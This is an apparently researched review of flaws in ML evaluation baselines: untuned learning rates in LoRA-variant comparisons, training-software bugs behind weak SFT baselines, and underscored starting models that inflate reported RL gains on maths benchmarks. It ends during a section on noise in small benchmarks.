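The comparison on commonsense questions with Gemma also includes all ten methods. The instruction-following comparison covers only LoRA and DoRA, and the remaining comparisons cover plain LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA.

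*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports similar results from a separate code base, with 20 variants, eight learning rates and one seed. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 11 points at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-4}$, where plain LoRA did best, the best variant led it by 0.08 points.

### Two curves that cross

For Qwen3-0.6B on maths, LoRA and PiSSA reach almost the same peak accuracy, but PiSSA peaks at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and LoRA at $2\times10^{-4}$. At LoRA's best rate, PiSSA's accuracy is already well below its peak. LoRA's accuracy then drops almost to zero at $2\times10^{-3}$, while PiSSA's declines more gently.

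| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 21.5 | 38.1 | PiSSA |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 48.4 | 49.4 | PiSSA |
| $6.3\times10^{-5}$ | 49.3 | 48.4 | LoRA |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 49.6 | 43.8 | LoRA |
| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | 47.1 | 34.4 | LoRA |
| $2\times10^{-3}$ | 1.3 | 17.4 | PiSSA |

A paper that used any one of these rates for both methods could truthfully say that it treated them identically. Depending on the rate, it could report that PiSSA won by nearly 17 points or that LoRA won by nearly 13, although their best scores differ by only 0.2.

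Something like this happened with PiSSA's published result. The PiSSA paper and the re-run both trained Llama 2 7B at rank 128 with batches of 128, so their averages over GSM8K and MATH can stand side by side:

| | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| PiSSA paper, rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 23.9 | 30.3 |
| Re-run, rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 22.7 | 29.8 |
| Re-run, best rate for each | 35.7 | 35.3 |

The re-run reproduced the published gain, so the 2024 measurement was sound. But the learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ was too low for both methods, and it hurt LoRA much more. With a better rate, LoRA gained 13 points and PiSSA gained 5.5.

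At a fixed learning rate, the batch size can determine which method scores higher. On Gemma at $2\times10^{-4}$, LoRA beat PiSSA by 0.9 points with a batch size of 16 but lost by 3.7 points with a batch size of 128. Larger batches mean fewer steps over the same data, which raises the best learning rate, and at 128 LoRA's best rate was above $2\times10^{-4}$.

### Why the best rates differ

The usual explanation starts with curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Take a single weight at distance $\theta$ from its best value, with loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

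$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\lambda\theta=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

A learning rate of $1/\lambda$ reaches the best value in one step. Above $2/\lambda$, each step ends farther from the best value than it began, and training diverges.

The best learning rate for one method can make another perform badly. Suppose one method has a curvature of 1 and another has 10. At a shared rate of 0.1, the second method reaches the minimum in one step, while the first still has 35% of the distance left after ten. At a shared rate of 1, the first reaches the minimum in one step, while the second ends each step nine times as far from it as before.

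A real model has many weights, and the curvature of its loss differs by direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. As the learning rate increases, training diverges first in that direction, so it limits the learning rate for all the others.

Lee and colleagues estimated this eigenvalue for each layer at the start of training. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's eigenvalue was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. For Init[AB] and MiLoRA, the eigenvalue was about twice LoRA's, and the best learning rates were 1.8 and 3.2 times lower, respectively.

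The rule predicts the direction of the difference in learning rate more reliably than its size. OLoRA and LoRA-GA had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower. On Gemma and Llama 2 7B, PiSSA's best rate at rank 128 was only 1.8 to 3.2 times lower than LoRA's. The formula describes plain gradient descent, but these models were trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. The starting curvature also cannot distinguish DoRA or LoFT from LoRA, because all three can start from the same point.

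PiSSA has higher curvature because it starts with larger matrices than LoRA does. Changing $B$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the layer's weights by $\delta A$ (times the scaling factor), so the same step moves the model further if $A$ is large. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the learning rate, the scaling factor and the initial size of the matrices can partly substitute for one another. It also reports results as good or better after replacing PiSSA's components of $W$ with scaled sine waves unrelated to the directions in $W$. This suggests that much of PiSSA's advantage at low learning rates comes from taking bigger steps. By the same reasoning, tuning LoRA's learning rate might shrink the lead that the paper's own method has over plain LoRA.

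### Where the low rate came from

The PiSSA team took its training recipe from Alpaca, an early chat model trained with full fine-tuning. Such a recipe is a poor source of settings for LoRA, which needs a higher learning rate. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), Thinking Machines swept learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The company does not have an adequate theory to explain the ratio.

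In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA with a tuned learning rate matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when applied to all layers. It fell behind when the data exceeded what its low-rank matrices could hold, and sometimes with large batches. Thinking Machines did not test PiSSA and listed it as an open question.

The best learning rate also depends on how the developer sets $\alpha$. Thinking Machines kept $\alpha$ at 32, so the factor $\alpha/r$ shrank as the rank grew, and the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha=r$, which keeps the factor at 1, and found that rank 4 needed a rate 5.6 times higher than rank 256 on Gemma. With this setting, a study that lowers the rank but keeps the same learning rate makes plain LoRA look worse than it is. This may account for some of the large low-rank gains claimed for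 DoRA and LoFT.

### How equal the peaks are

The re-run does not settle LoFT's claim, though. In the test closest to LoFT's, which trained Gemma-3-1B on commonsense questions at rank 4, all ten methods peaked at about 37%. Guessing on those eight multiple-choice tests would average about 35%, so the methods had barely learned the task and would score alike whatever their merits. In the LoFT paper, Llama 7B scored 75% at the same rank, so a fair test would tune plain LoRA on a model of that size.

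The Qwen result has a milder form of the same problem. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models for its main reinforcement learning experiments on maths because Qwen's pretraining already included data that improves maths performance. Fine-tuning may improve such a model less, which would shrink the differences between methods. The Llama results are therefore better evidence that the methods perform equally well on maths, although each Llama score comes from one run. A gap of 1.75 points on code means little because one of the two tests, HumanEval, has only about 160 problems and a standard error of nearly 4 points.

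Lee and colleagues also appear to have used the test benchmarks to choose the best learning rates. That slightly inflates every method's peak score, but it should hardly affect the gaps between methods, since they all had the same grid.

Some differences between tuned methods look real. On Gemma maths, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks up to 32, then led by 0.2 to 0.3 points at ranks 128 and 256. With accuracies around 20%, a 1.67-point gap is close to a tenth of the score. Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern, with PiSSA 1.0 point behind at rank 8 and 0.1 behind at rank 128. DoRA led LoRA by 1.1 points on Gemma maths at rank 8, but that is its largest lead across seven ranks and two tasks, so luck probably contributed.

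The re-run also left out at least one serious candidate, LoRA-One, which refines LoRA-GA. The LoRA-One paper had already reported a lead of about 2% on Llama over plain LoRA, even after sweeping plain LoRA's learning rate. Lee and colleagues name LoRA-One as a possible exception.

### Peak score against ease of tuning

A method's peak score is its score at the best learning rate. Many users will try only one or two rates, so how much the score drops at other rates matters as much to them as the peak.

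On Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA and its variants scored near their peaks over similarly wide ranges of learning rates. Five of the 13 rates brought LoRA within a point of its own peak, compared with four for PiSSA, five for DoRA and six for MiLoRA. The methods differ much more at rates further from the peak. On Llama 2 7B with batches of 128, LoRA scored 35.7% on maths at its best rate and zero at the next rate tested, which was less than twice as high. At that higher rate, PiSSA still scored 27.8% and Init[AB] scored 34.5%. These are single runs, but they favour Init[AB] for a user who might set the rate slightly too high. Papers can measure this advantage by reporting scores against the number of settings tried, which a later section discusses.

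The PiSSA, DoRA and LoFT teams do not appear to have published replies to the re-run. PiSSA also claimed faster learning, which a final score may not capture. But when Lee and colleagues trained Gemma on as few as 5,000 examples, or about 78 steps, the tuned methods still scored about the same. PiSSA does learn faster than LoRA at a low learning rate, but raising LoRA's learning rate also makes it learn faster.

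Shared settings can hurt the variants too. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, turning on dropout, a common technique that randomly blanks some inputs during training, cut LoRA-GA's GSM8K accuracy from 72.0% to 51.3% but barely affected most other methods. A comparison that used dropout for every method would have made LoRA-GA look weak, even though its users could avoid the problem by setting the dropout rate to zero.

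## Software bugs and undisclosed settings in supervised fine-tuning baselines

Plain LoRA lost to PiSSA because of a learning rate that the paper disclosed. Other baselines are weak because bugs made the training software do something different from what the settings specified, which no list of settings would reveal. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods* (April 2026), Limozin and colleagues found two such bugs behind the SFT baseline in a group of papers on mathematical reasoning. After they fixed the bugs, the standard method that those papers claimed to beat scored higher on maths than any of the new methods.

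### The claim under test

Teams that train language models to solve maths problems usually first use SFT on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, and then reinforcement learning (RL) with a program that checks the final answers. The usual RL algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, typically eight, and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. It then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

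If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none scores better than the others, so GRPO learns nothing from the problem. SFT can teach the model to solve such problems, but it may also make the model copy the training examples too rigidly. Mixed-policy methods combine SFT and RL in a single stage, and the papers that introduced them report that this works better than running one after the other.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, in which one of the eight solutions to each problem comes from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. A correct solution scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. If the model's own seven attempts all fail, the group average is 1/8, and the expert solution scores 7/8 above it. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 7/8, and the expert solution scores only 1/8 above it. The model therefore imitates the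 expert mostly on problems it cannot yet solve.

Four other methods mix the two kinds of training differently:

- ReLIFT, from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, collects the problems on which every attempt fails and does a step of SFT whenever it has enough of them.
- SRFT, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, applies both losses at once, with weights that depend on how uncertain the model is.
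- Prefix-RFT, from Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, gives the model the opening of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT, from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, switches between SFT and RL according to how often the model's attempts succeed.

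On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1 over six maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by RL and 44.1 for SFT alone. The lead over SFT followed by RL is only 1.9 points, so a fairly small fault in the SFT stage could reverse it. Yan and colleagues also report a lead of 6.4 points over earlier RL methods that used no expert solutions, and a faulty SFT baseline would not affect that result.

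### Gradients that never reached the update

A batch of 64 long solutions rarely fits into GPU memory, so training software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. This is called gradient accumulation. DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training on many GPUs, can save more GPU memory by moving the optimiser's data to the computer's main memory. When a run used both techniques, DeepSpeed updated the weights using only the gradients from the first and last micro-batches, and gave no error message.

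If eight GPUs each process one solution at a time, a batch of 64 consists of eight micro-batches, and each update reflects 16 solutions instead of 64. If the order of the data changes on each pass, a given solution has a $1-(3/4)^3$, or 58%, chance of affecting the weights at least once in three passes. The updates are also noisier, because an average over 16 solutions has twice the random error of an average over 64. Each update still tends to lower the loss, so the training curve can look normal, whereas the sampler bug in Li's study was visible in its identical scores.

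Several popular training programs, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, rely on DeepSpeed. The bug could affect SFT in any of them, but only in runs that combined gradient accumulation with the offloaded optimiser.

### A mean of means

The second bug was in OpenRLHF itself. The SFT loss for a batch should be the average over all its tokens, but OpenRLHF took the average on each GPU and then averaged those averages. If GPU $k$ holds $n_k$ tokens with a total loss of $S_k$, and there are $D$ GPUs, the two formulas are

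$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OpenRLHF}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_k\frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

OpenRLHF's loss matches the correct loss only when every GPU has the same number of tokens or the same average loss. If one GPU has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.4 and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, the correct loss is $(400+3600)/5000=0.80$, while OpenRLHF's is $(0.4+0.9)/2=0.65$.

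The incorrect weights matter more than the incorrect total. Every token should have a weight of 1/5,000, but OpenRLHF gave tokens in the small batch a weight of 1/2,000 and tokens in the large batch 1/8,000, so a token in the small batch counted four times as much as one in the large batch. DeepSeek-R1's solutions in the training data average about 4,200 tokens, and the longest are about twice as long. Yan and colleagues treat a longer solution as a sign of a harder problem, so the bug probably shifted training towards easier problems.

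In OpenRLHF, a token's weight depended on which other solutions happened to be on the same GPU. The software therefore didn't give every solution equal weight regardless of length either, though that would have been a defensible choice. Daniel and Michael Han of the software company Unsloth had described a similar averaging error in other training software in October 2024.

### The SFT score before and after the repair

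Limozin and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF with and without the bugs. They also ran it in verl, a separate program, without DeepSpeed. The averages below cover five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, so they differ slightly from the maths averages above.

| SFT run | Average |
|---|---|
| Published in the LUFFY paper | 44.4 |
| Published in the ReLIFT paper | 49.0 |
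| Published in the SRFT paper | 49.7 |
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |
| verl with SRFT's settings for SFT | 48.3 |

The two fixes added 5.7 points, most of it from the DeepSpeed fix. The repaired runs used the learning rate ($5\times10^{-5}$), batch size (64) and number of passes (three) published for LUFFY's baseline, so the gain did not come from a new hyperparameter search. The repaired OpenRLHF closely matches verl, which is good evidence that neither has another large bug. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since accepted the fix.

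The bugs did not affect LUFFY itself, because Yan and colleagues trained it in verl. According to Limozin and colleagues, Yan's team used OpenRLHF for the SFT baseline, though the LUFFY paper's description of its set-up names only verl. The two-stage baseline started from the same SFT model, so the bugs affected it too. On the six maths benchmarks, RL raised that model's score by 4.1 points, from 44.1 to 48.2. In the repaired pipeline, RL raised the score by 4.8 points, from 52.2 to 57.0. Nearly all of the old two-stage baseline's deficit therefore existed before RL began.

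The bugs do not fully explain LUFFY's SFT score, however. Even with both bugs, the re-run scored 3.9 points higher than the published baseline, so something else must also differ, perhaps the test conditions.

### A learning rate ten times lower

Fu and colleagues report a learning rate for SRFT's SFT baseline that is ten times lower than the one Yan and colleagues report, although both say they followed the SFT recipe of the open model OpenR1-Qwen-7B. Fu and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$ with batches of 128, and Yan and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 64. For the same number of passes over the data, the larger batches also halve the number of updates. Fu and colleagues write that they tuned all the baselines, but the re-run suggests that this one was far from its best.

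SRFT scored 55.9 on the benchmarks in the table. It leads SFT by 7.6 points when SFT uses Fu and colleagues' settings and by 2.1 points when SFT uses the higher learning rate. The lead in the SRFT paper was about 6.2 points, because the published SFT score was 1.4 points higher than the re-run with the same settings. The higher learning rate removes most of the lead, whether the starting figure is 7.6 or 6.2 points.

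In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, Fu and colleagues instead report a lead of 9.0 points in maths over RL methods that start without SFT. A better SFT baseline does not affect that claim.

The SRFT run also shows that bugs are hard to diagnose from a score. It used working software with poorly chosen settings, yet it scored 48.3, the same as the run with both bugs.

### Inherited scores and missing configurations

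Prefix-RFT's weak baselines come from LUFFY. In Huang and colleagues' main table, every score for RL, SFT, RL with an added SFT loss, and SFT followed by RL matches the LUFFY paper to the last digit. Yet the text describes these as results "in our setting" and cites the RL baseline's strength as evidence that the comparison is solid. A copied score can't confirm that the new experiments were set up correctly. A reader who saw 44.1 for SFT in both papers could also easily mistake one faulty result for two independent measurements.

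For ReLIFT, Ma and colleagues tried to tune the SFT baseline. They tested batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256 and learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$ on a small sample, then chose 64 and $5\times10^{-5}$. They used Llama-Factory, which the DeepSpeed bug can affect, but Limozin and colleagues could not find the exact configuration, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the run used the offloaded optimiser. The published score of 49.0 is close to that of the buggy re-run, but the SRFT case shows that bad settings can produce the same score.

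If the bug did affect ReLIFT's baseline, it would also have skewed the batch-size search. A larger batch would only have added micro-batches between the first and the last, all of which would have been ignored. Raising the batch size from 64 to 256 would then have cut the number of updates to a quarter without making any of them more accurate. The search would therefore have favoured the smallest batch, even if a larger one would work better without the bug.

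Ma and colleagues' results table also appears to contain a copying error. The row for RL with an added SFT loss lists the same average answer length as the SFT row on all six benchmarks, and the same accuracy on three. Two separately trained models would not match so exactly.

The evidence is even weaker in the case of HPT. Lv and colleagues report that it beat both LUFFY and the two-stage method, and that it led the strongest baseline by 7 points on the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems. They give no details of their SFT settings and say only that they tried to follow earlier work closely. Limozin and colleagues assume that HPT and ReLIFT used the faulty software but acknowledge that they could not verify this.

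The two bugs are therefore known to have caused the faulty baseline in LUFFY and, through copying, the one in Prefix-RFT. SRFT's faulty baseline was caused by the learning rate, and the cause is unknown for ReLIFT and HPT. The correction's abstract attributes faulty baselines in "numerous" papers to the two bugs, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

### The two-stage method after the repair

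Limozin and colleagues then trained the full pipeline in verl (SFT, then 500 steps of RL) on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried a version with 50 RL steps on Qwen. The scores below for the mixed methods come from each method's own paper, except for the two starred methods, which Limozin and colleagues measured. "Other subjects" is the average of three tests outside maths (ARC-c, GPQA and MMLU-Pro).

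| | Qwen, maths | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | **57.0** | 59.9 | **43.7** |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4* |
| ReLIFT | – | 59.5 | 15.6* |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | **62.5** | 16.2 |
| HPT | – | – | 21.5 |

On maths with Qwen, the two-stage method scores 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best of the mixed methods. SFT alone scores higher than LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, and it beats ReLIFT by 53.8 to 52.6 on the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used.

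The lead on Llama is 22.2 points, far more than expected from two bugs that lowered the score on Qwen by less than 6 points. Much of the lead probably comes from the training data. Ma and colleagues found the full dataset too hard for Llama and used only solutions shorter than 2,048 tokens, and their SFT model solved 28.6% of the problems in MATH-500. Limozin and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and their SFT model solved 68.4%. Their RL training then started with a model that already earned about 60% of the available reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT stayed below 30% for all 500 steps.

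Limozin and colleagues used a long system prompt for every Llama run, which could have put the mixed methods at a disadvantage. The LUFFY and ReLIFT teams had both dropped that prompt because Llama could not follow it. The prompt seems to have done ReLIFT little harm, since its average on the four maths benchmarks shared by the re-run and the original ReLIFT paper was 15.8 in the re-run and 14.9 in the original.

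### Subjects outside maths

SRFT, a mixed-training method, still has the best result outside maths, 2.6 points above the repaired pipeline. A longer LUFFY run, which the table omits, also beats the pipeline outside maths. After 860 steps instead of 500, LUFFY scored 61.8 on the other subjects but only 50.4 on maths.

These leads are uncertain because GPQA's 198 questions alone give the three-test average a standard error of about 1.2 points. But the leads are large enough that the results with the repaired baseline do not refute the claim that mixing helps a model keep its skills in other subjects.

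The repair does weaken the argument that SFT itself ruins those skills. In the LUFFY paper, SFT followed by RL scored 44.8 on the other subjects, 13 points below LUFFY. The repaired version scored 59.9. Only part of that improvement came from the SFT stage, where the score rose from 47.5 to 52.4. RL lowered the score by 2.7 points in the original pipeline and raised it by 7.5 in the new one, a difference that the SFT bugs do not obviously explain.

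The choice of SFT data may matter as much as the order of the stages. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than RL when it uses a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of generated solutions. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reports a similar result for an RL method that trains a model to predict the next passage of a text through reasoning. Researchers had compared that method mainly with conventional SFT, but SFT on a better mixture of data beat it.

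### The correction by its own standard

Limozin and colleagues averaged their own results over three seeds, but compared them with published scores or single runs of the rival methods. Their run of LUFFY scored 46.3 on maths, 3.8 points below the published 50.1. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 points for their SFT average and 0.5 for the short pipeline. Their set-up probably suited LUFFY less well than the original one did, or the test-time settings differed. The two-stage method's lead over LUFFY is 10.7 points using the re-run score and 6.9 using the published one.

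The RL stage of the repaired pipeline also had an advantage. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Limozin and colleagues set a looser limit for increases (28%) than for decreases (20%), a refinement introduced after GRPO that is missing from the published formulas for LUFFY and ReLIFT. This may have raised the pipeline's score after RL (57.0), but it didn't affect the SFT score (52.2), because that model was trained without RL.

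The methods also used different amounts of computing. By Limozin and colleagues' formula, LUFFY needed $6.7\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and ReLIFT $8.8\times10^{19}$. They report $3.6\times10^{19}$ for the short pipeline, and the same formula gives about $14.5\times10^{19}$ for the full one. The full pipeline, which scored 57.0, therefore used roughly twice as much computing as LUFFY. The short pipeline is the fairer comparison, and its score of 55.6 still beats every mixed method on maths. However, it needed an RL learning rate five times the usual one, and the mixed methods had no such adjustment.

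These weaknesses affect the size of the lead more than its direction. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had also found that SFT followed by RL outperformed methods that mix the two, and questioned whether results from only about 46,000 examples would hold with more data. None of the five criticised teams appears to have published a reply to Limozin and colleagues. The ICML 2026 version of the Prefix-RFT paper still contains the SFT scores copied from LUFFY.

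Limozin and colleagues leave open whether mixed training would help a model that has already had a proper SFT stage. None of the five papers reports that experiment, since they argue that mixing makes the separate stage unnecessary. One LUFFY run took 77 hours on eight GPUs, so three such runs from the repaired SFT model, each with a different seed, would take about 1,850 GPU-hours.

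## Reinforcement learning gains measured from a starting model scored too low

The SFT baselines behind LUFFY and SRFT were weak because something went wrong in training. In many RL papers, the main baseline is the model before RL. Researchers do not train that baseline, so its score depends only on how they test it. If the test suits the starting model poorly, the model scores too low, and part of the reported gain only makes up for that low score.

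Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) raised this problem in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven widely shared papers, some of which reported that models got better at maths when trained with random rewards or no outside reward. They concluded that in most of the seven, it was unclear how much RL had improved the models.

### How a test lowers a score

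Let $a_0$ be the starting model's accuracy under a test that suits it and $a_1$ the trained model's. Suppose the test in the paper costs them $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ points. The measured gain is then

$$(a_1-\ell_1)-(a_0-\ell_0)=(a_1-a_0)+(\ell_0-\ell_1).$$

A bad test inflates the gain only if it lowers the starting model's score more than the trained model's. This is likely, because RL rewards any answer that passes the checker and so adapts the model to the test's conditions.

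Answer extraction is the simplest example. A program searches the response for a final answer, often inside a LaTeX box, and marks the response wrong if it finds none. A model that solves 60% of the problems but omits the box from a fifth of its correct answers scores 48%. Training that only teaches it to include the box would raise its score by 12 points.

A limit on answer length has a similar effect because a response cut off before its last line has no final answer. Under a tight limit, RL that shortens answers or stops the model from repeating itself raises the score even if the model solves no new problems.

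The prompt also affects the starting model's score, because a pretrained model may do badly with a chat template's special markers, while a chat model often does worse without them. Solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) show a pretrained model what an answer looks like and where to stop. Without these examples (zero-shot), the model has no demonstration of the format, which it would learn during RL.

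A model that gives token $i$ a score $z_i$ picks that token with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T=1$ have 98% and 2% at $T=0.1$. A very low temperature can make a model repeat itself, and a high one adds random mistakes. RL usually makes a model more certain of its choices, so the temperature tends to matter less after training.

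### The seven papers

Chandak and colleagues compared the starting model's score in each paper with its score in the Qwen developers' own releases, or in a standardised re-test from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). They ran no models themselves. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score in the paper was lower than the starting model's score in the release or re-test.

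Some of these comparisons use a few-shot score before training and a zero-shot score after it. Chandak and colleagues admit that this is not entirely fair, but argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat what a change of prompt achieves without any training. This is a sensible test of whether the training was worth doing, but it does not show that the zero-shot starting score was wrong.

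Two of the seven, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), reward a model for being confident. In another, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards that carry little or no information about the right answer. A summary of the critique, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the fault alleged in each:

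| Paper | What earns the reward | Alleged fault in the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Random, incorrect or merely well-formatted answers, among others | Starting score far below the one found elsewhere |
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone* | Low entropy (high confidence) | An answer format that the starting model did not follow |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* | Correct answers to a single problem | Temperature too low |
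| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | "Self-certainty", another measure of confidence | Zero-shot prompt, poor output format |
| *VeriFree* | A high probability for the reference answer | Temperature of 0, against the Qwen3 developers' advice |
| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | Low entropy | Temperature too low |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Agreement with the model's other answers | Starting scores lower than in practice, cause uncertain |

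The one-example paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the same starting model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Their score is imprecise, however, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs.

The one-example paper also reports a 27.4-point gain from training that only encouraged more varied token choices, with no reward for correct answers, as *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* points out. Training without any information about the answers can hardly have taught the model much maths, so the starting score was probably low for reasons other than weak maths ability.

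### Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. They scored the starting model at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues scored it at 64.3%. Prabhu co-wrote both the critique and that re-test, so the two are not independent, but SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, from two other teams, had already reported similar scores of 63.6% and 64.8%.

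| Reward | After training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Most common answer of the starting model | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Correct answer, one training example | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Selected incorrect answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher starting score, the reward for boxed answers appears to produce no improvement, although that run reached 71.4% halfway through before declining. Baobao Algorithm Notes puts the paper's corrected improvement at roughly 5%, which is close to the improvement from random rewards but far below that from correct rewards.

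Shao and colleagues measured the low starting score using the Qwen developers' default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

### Would a better test raise both scores?

A reader of the critique objected that the last column of the table mixes two tests. A better test might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ would be equal and the original gains would still be correct. Running the starting and trained models through the same test would show whether this is so. The reader also found 49% believable, because the Qwen developers' report lists only 55.4% for this model, even with four solved examples in the prompt.

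The critics replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset. They agreed that testing all the models in one set-up would be better, but said that to their knowledge none of the papers had released its trained models. They also accepted the reader's narrower reading of the critique, which was that the papers had given too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions, not that the conclusions had been shown to be false.

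Shao and colleagues' preprint of June 2025 supplied much of the missing evidence. In an appendix, they tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Responses with a readable final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1% |
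| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

They then trained and tested models with each prompt. The runs with the first three prompts ended at similar scores, although they started up to 13.8 points apart, so the low starting score inflated the gain. With the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, a model that ends near 78.5% gains about 15 points instead of 29 from training with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues call their results robust to the choice of prompt, which is fair for the final scores but not for the size of the gain.

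Each model used the same prompt in training and testing, so the experiment does not show how a model trained with the default prompt would score when tested with a different one.

Failed answer extraction may account for much of the loss under the default prompt. If the unreadable responses had been correct as often as the readable ones, the score would have been 62.6%. But the prompt with the most readable answers did not get the highest score, so prompts must also change how the model solves problems. Under the default prompt, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those responses right and 28.0% of the others. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without training.

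With the placeholder text, the starting model scored within 2 points of the model trained on random rewards. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 questions, so the two are indistinguishable. But Shao and colleagues say that random text does not always help, and they presumably featured this example because it scored so well. Its 68.8% is therefore probably partly luck.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same test on the starting model and on other RL-trained versions of it. The model scored 64.3% before RL and 76.5% to 79.4% after it, depending on the method. Correct rewards do improve this model, but the gain is about half as large as it appears when measured from a starting score of 49.4%.

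Trained models also became available. Shao and colleagues scored a released checkpoint from the one-example team, a trained version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, at 71.2%. They had scored the starting model at 41.6%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found 64.6%. The gain is 29.6 points from the first figure and 6.6 from the second. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also links to the Spurious Rewards team's own trained models, so anyone can now run the comparison the reader wanted.

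### Noise on a 30-question test

Many RL papers also report scores on AIME, which has 30 questions, so each question is worth about 3.3 points out of 100. Each question is worth 2.5 points on AMC 2023, another competition, which has 40 questions, and 0.2 points on MATH-500.

Suppose a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ each time it tries. For a test of $n$ questions, the standard deviation of the score across runs, in points, is

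$$\frac{100}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\frac{50}{\sqrt n}.$$

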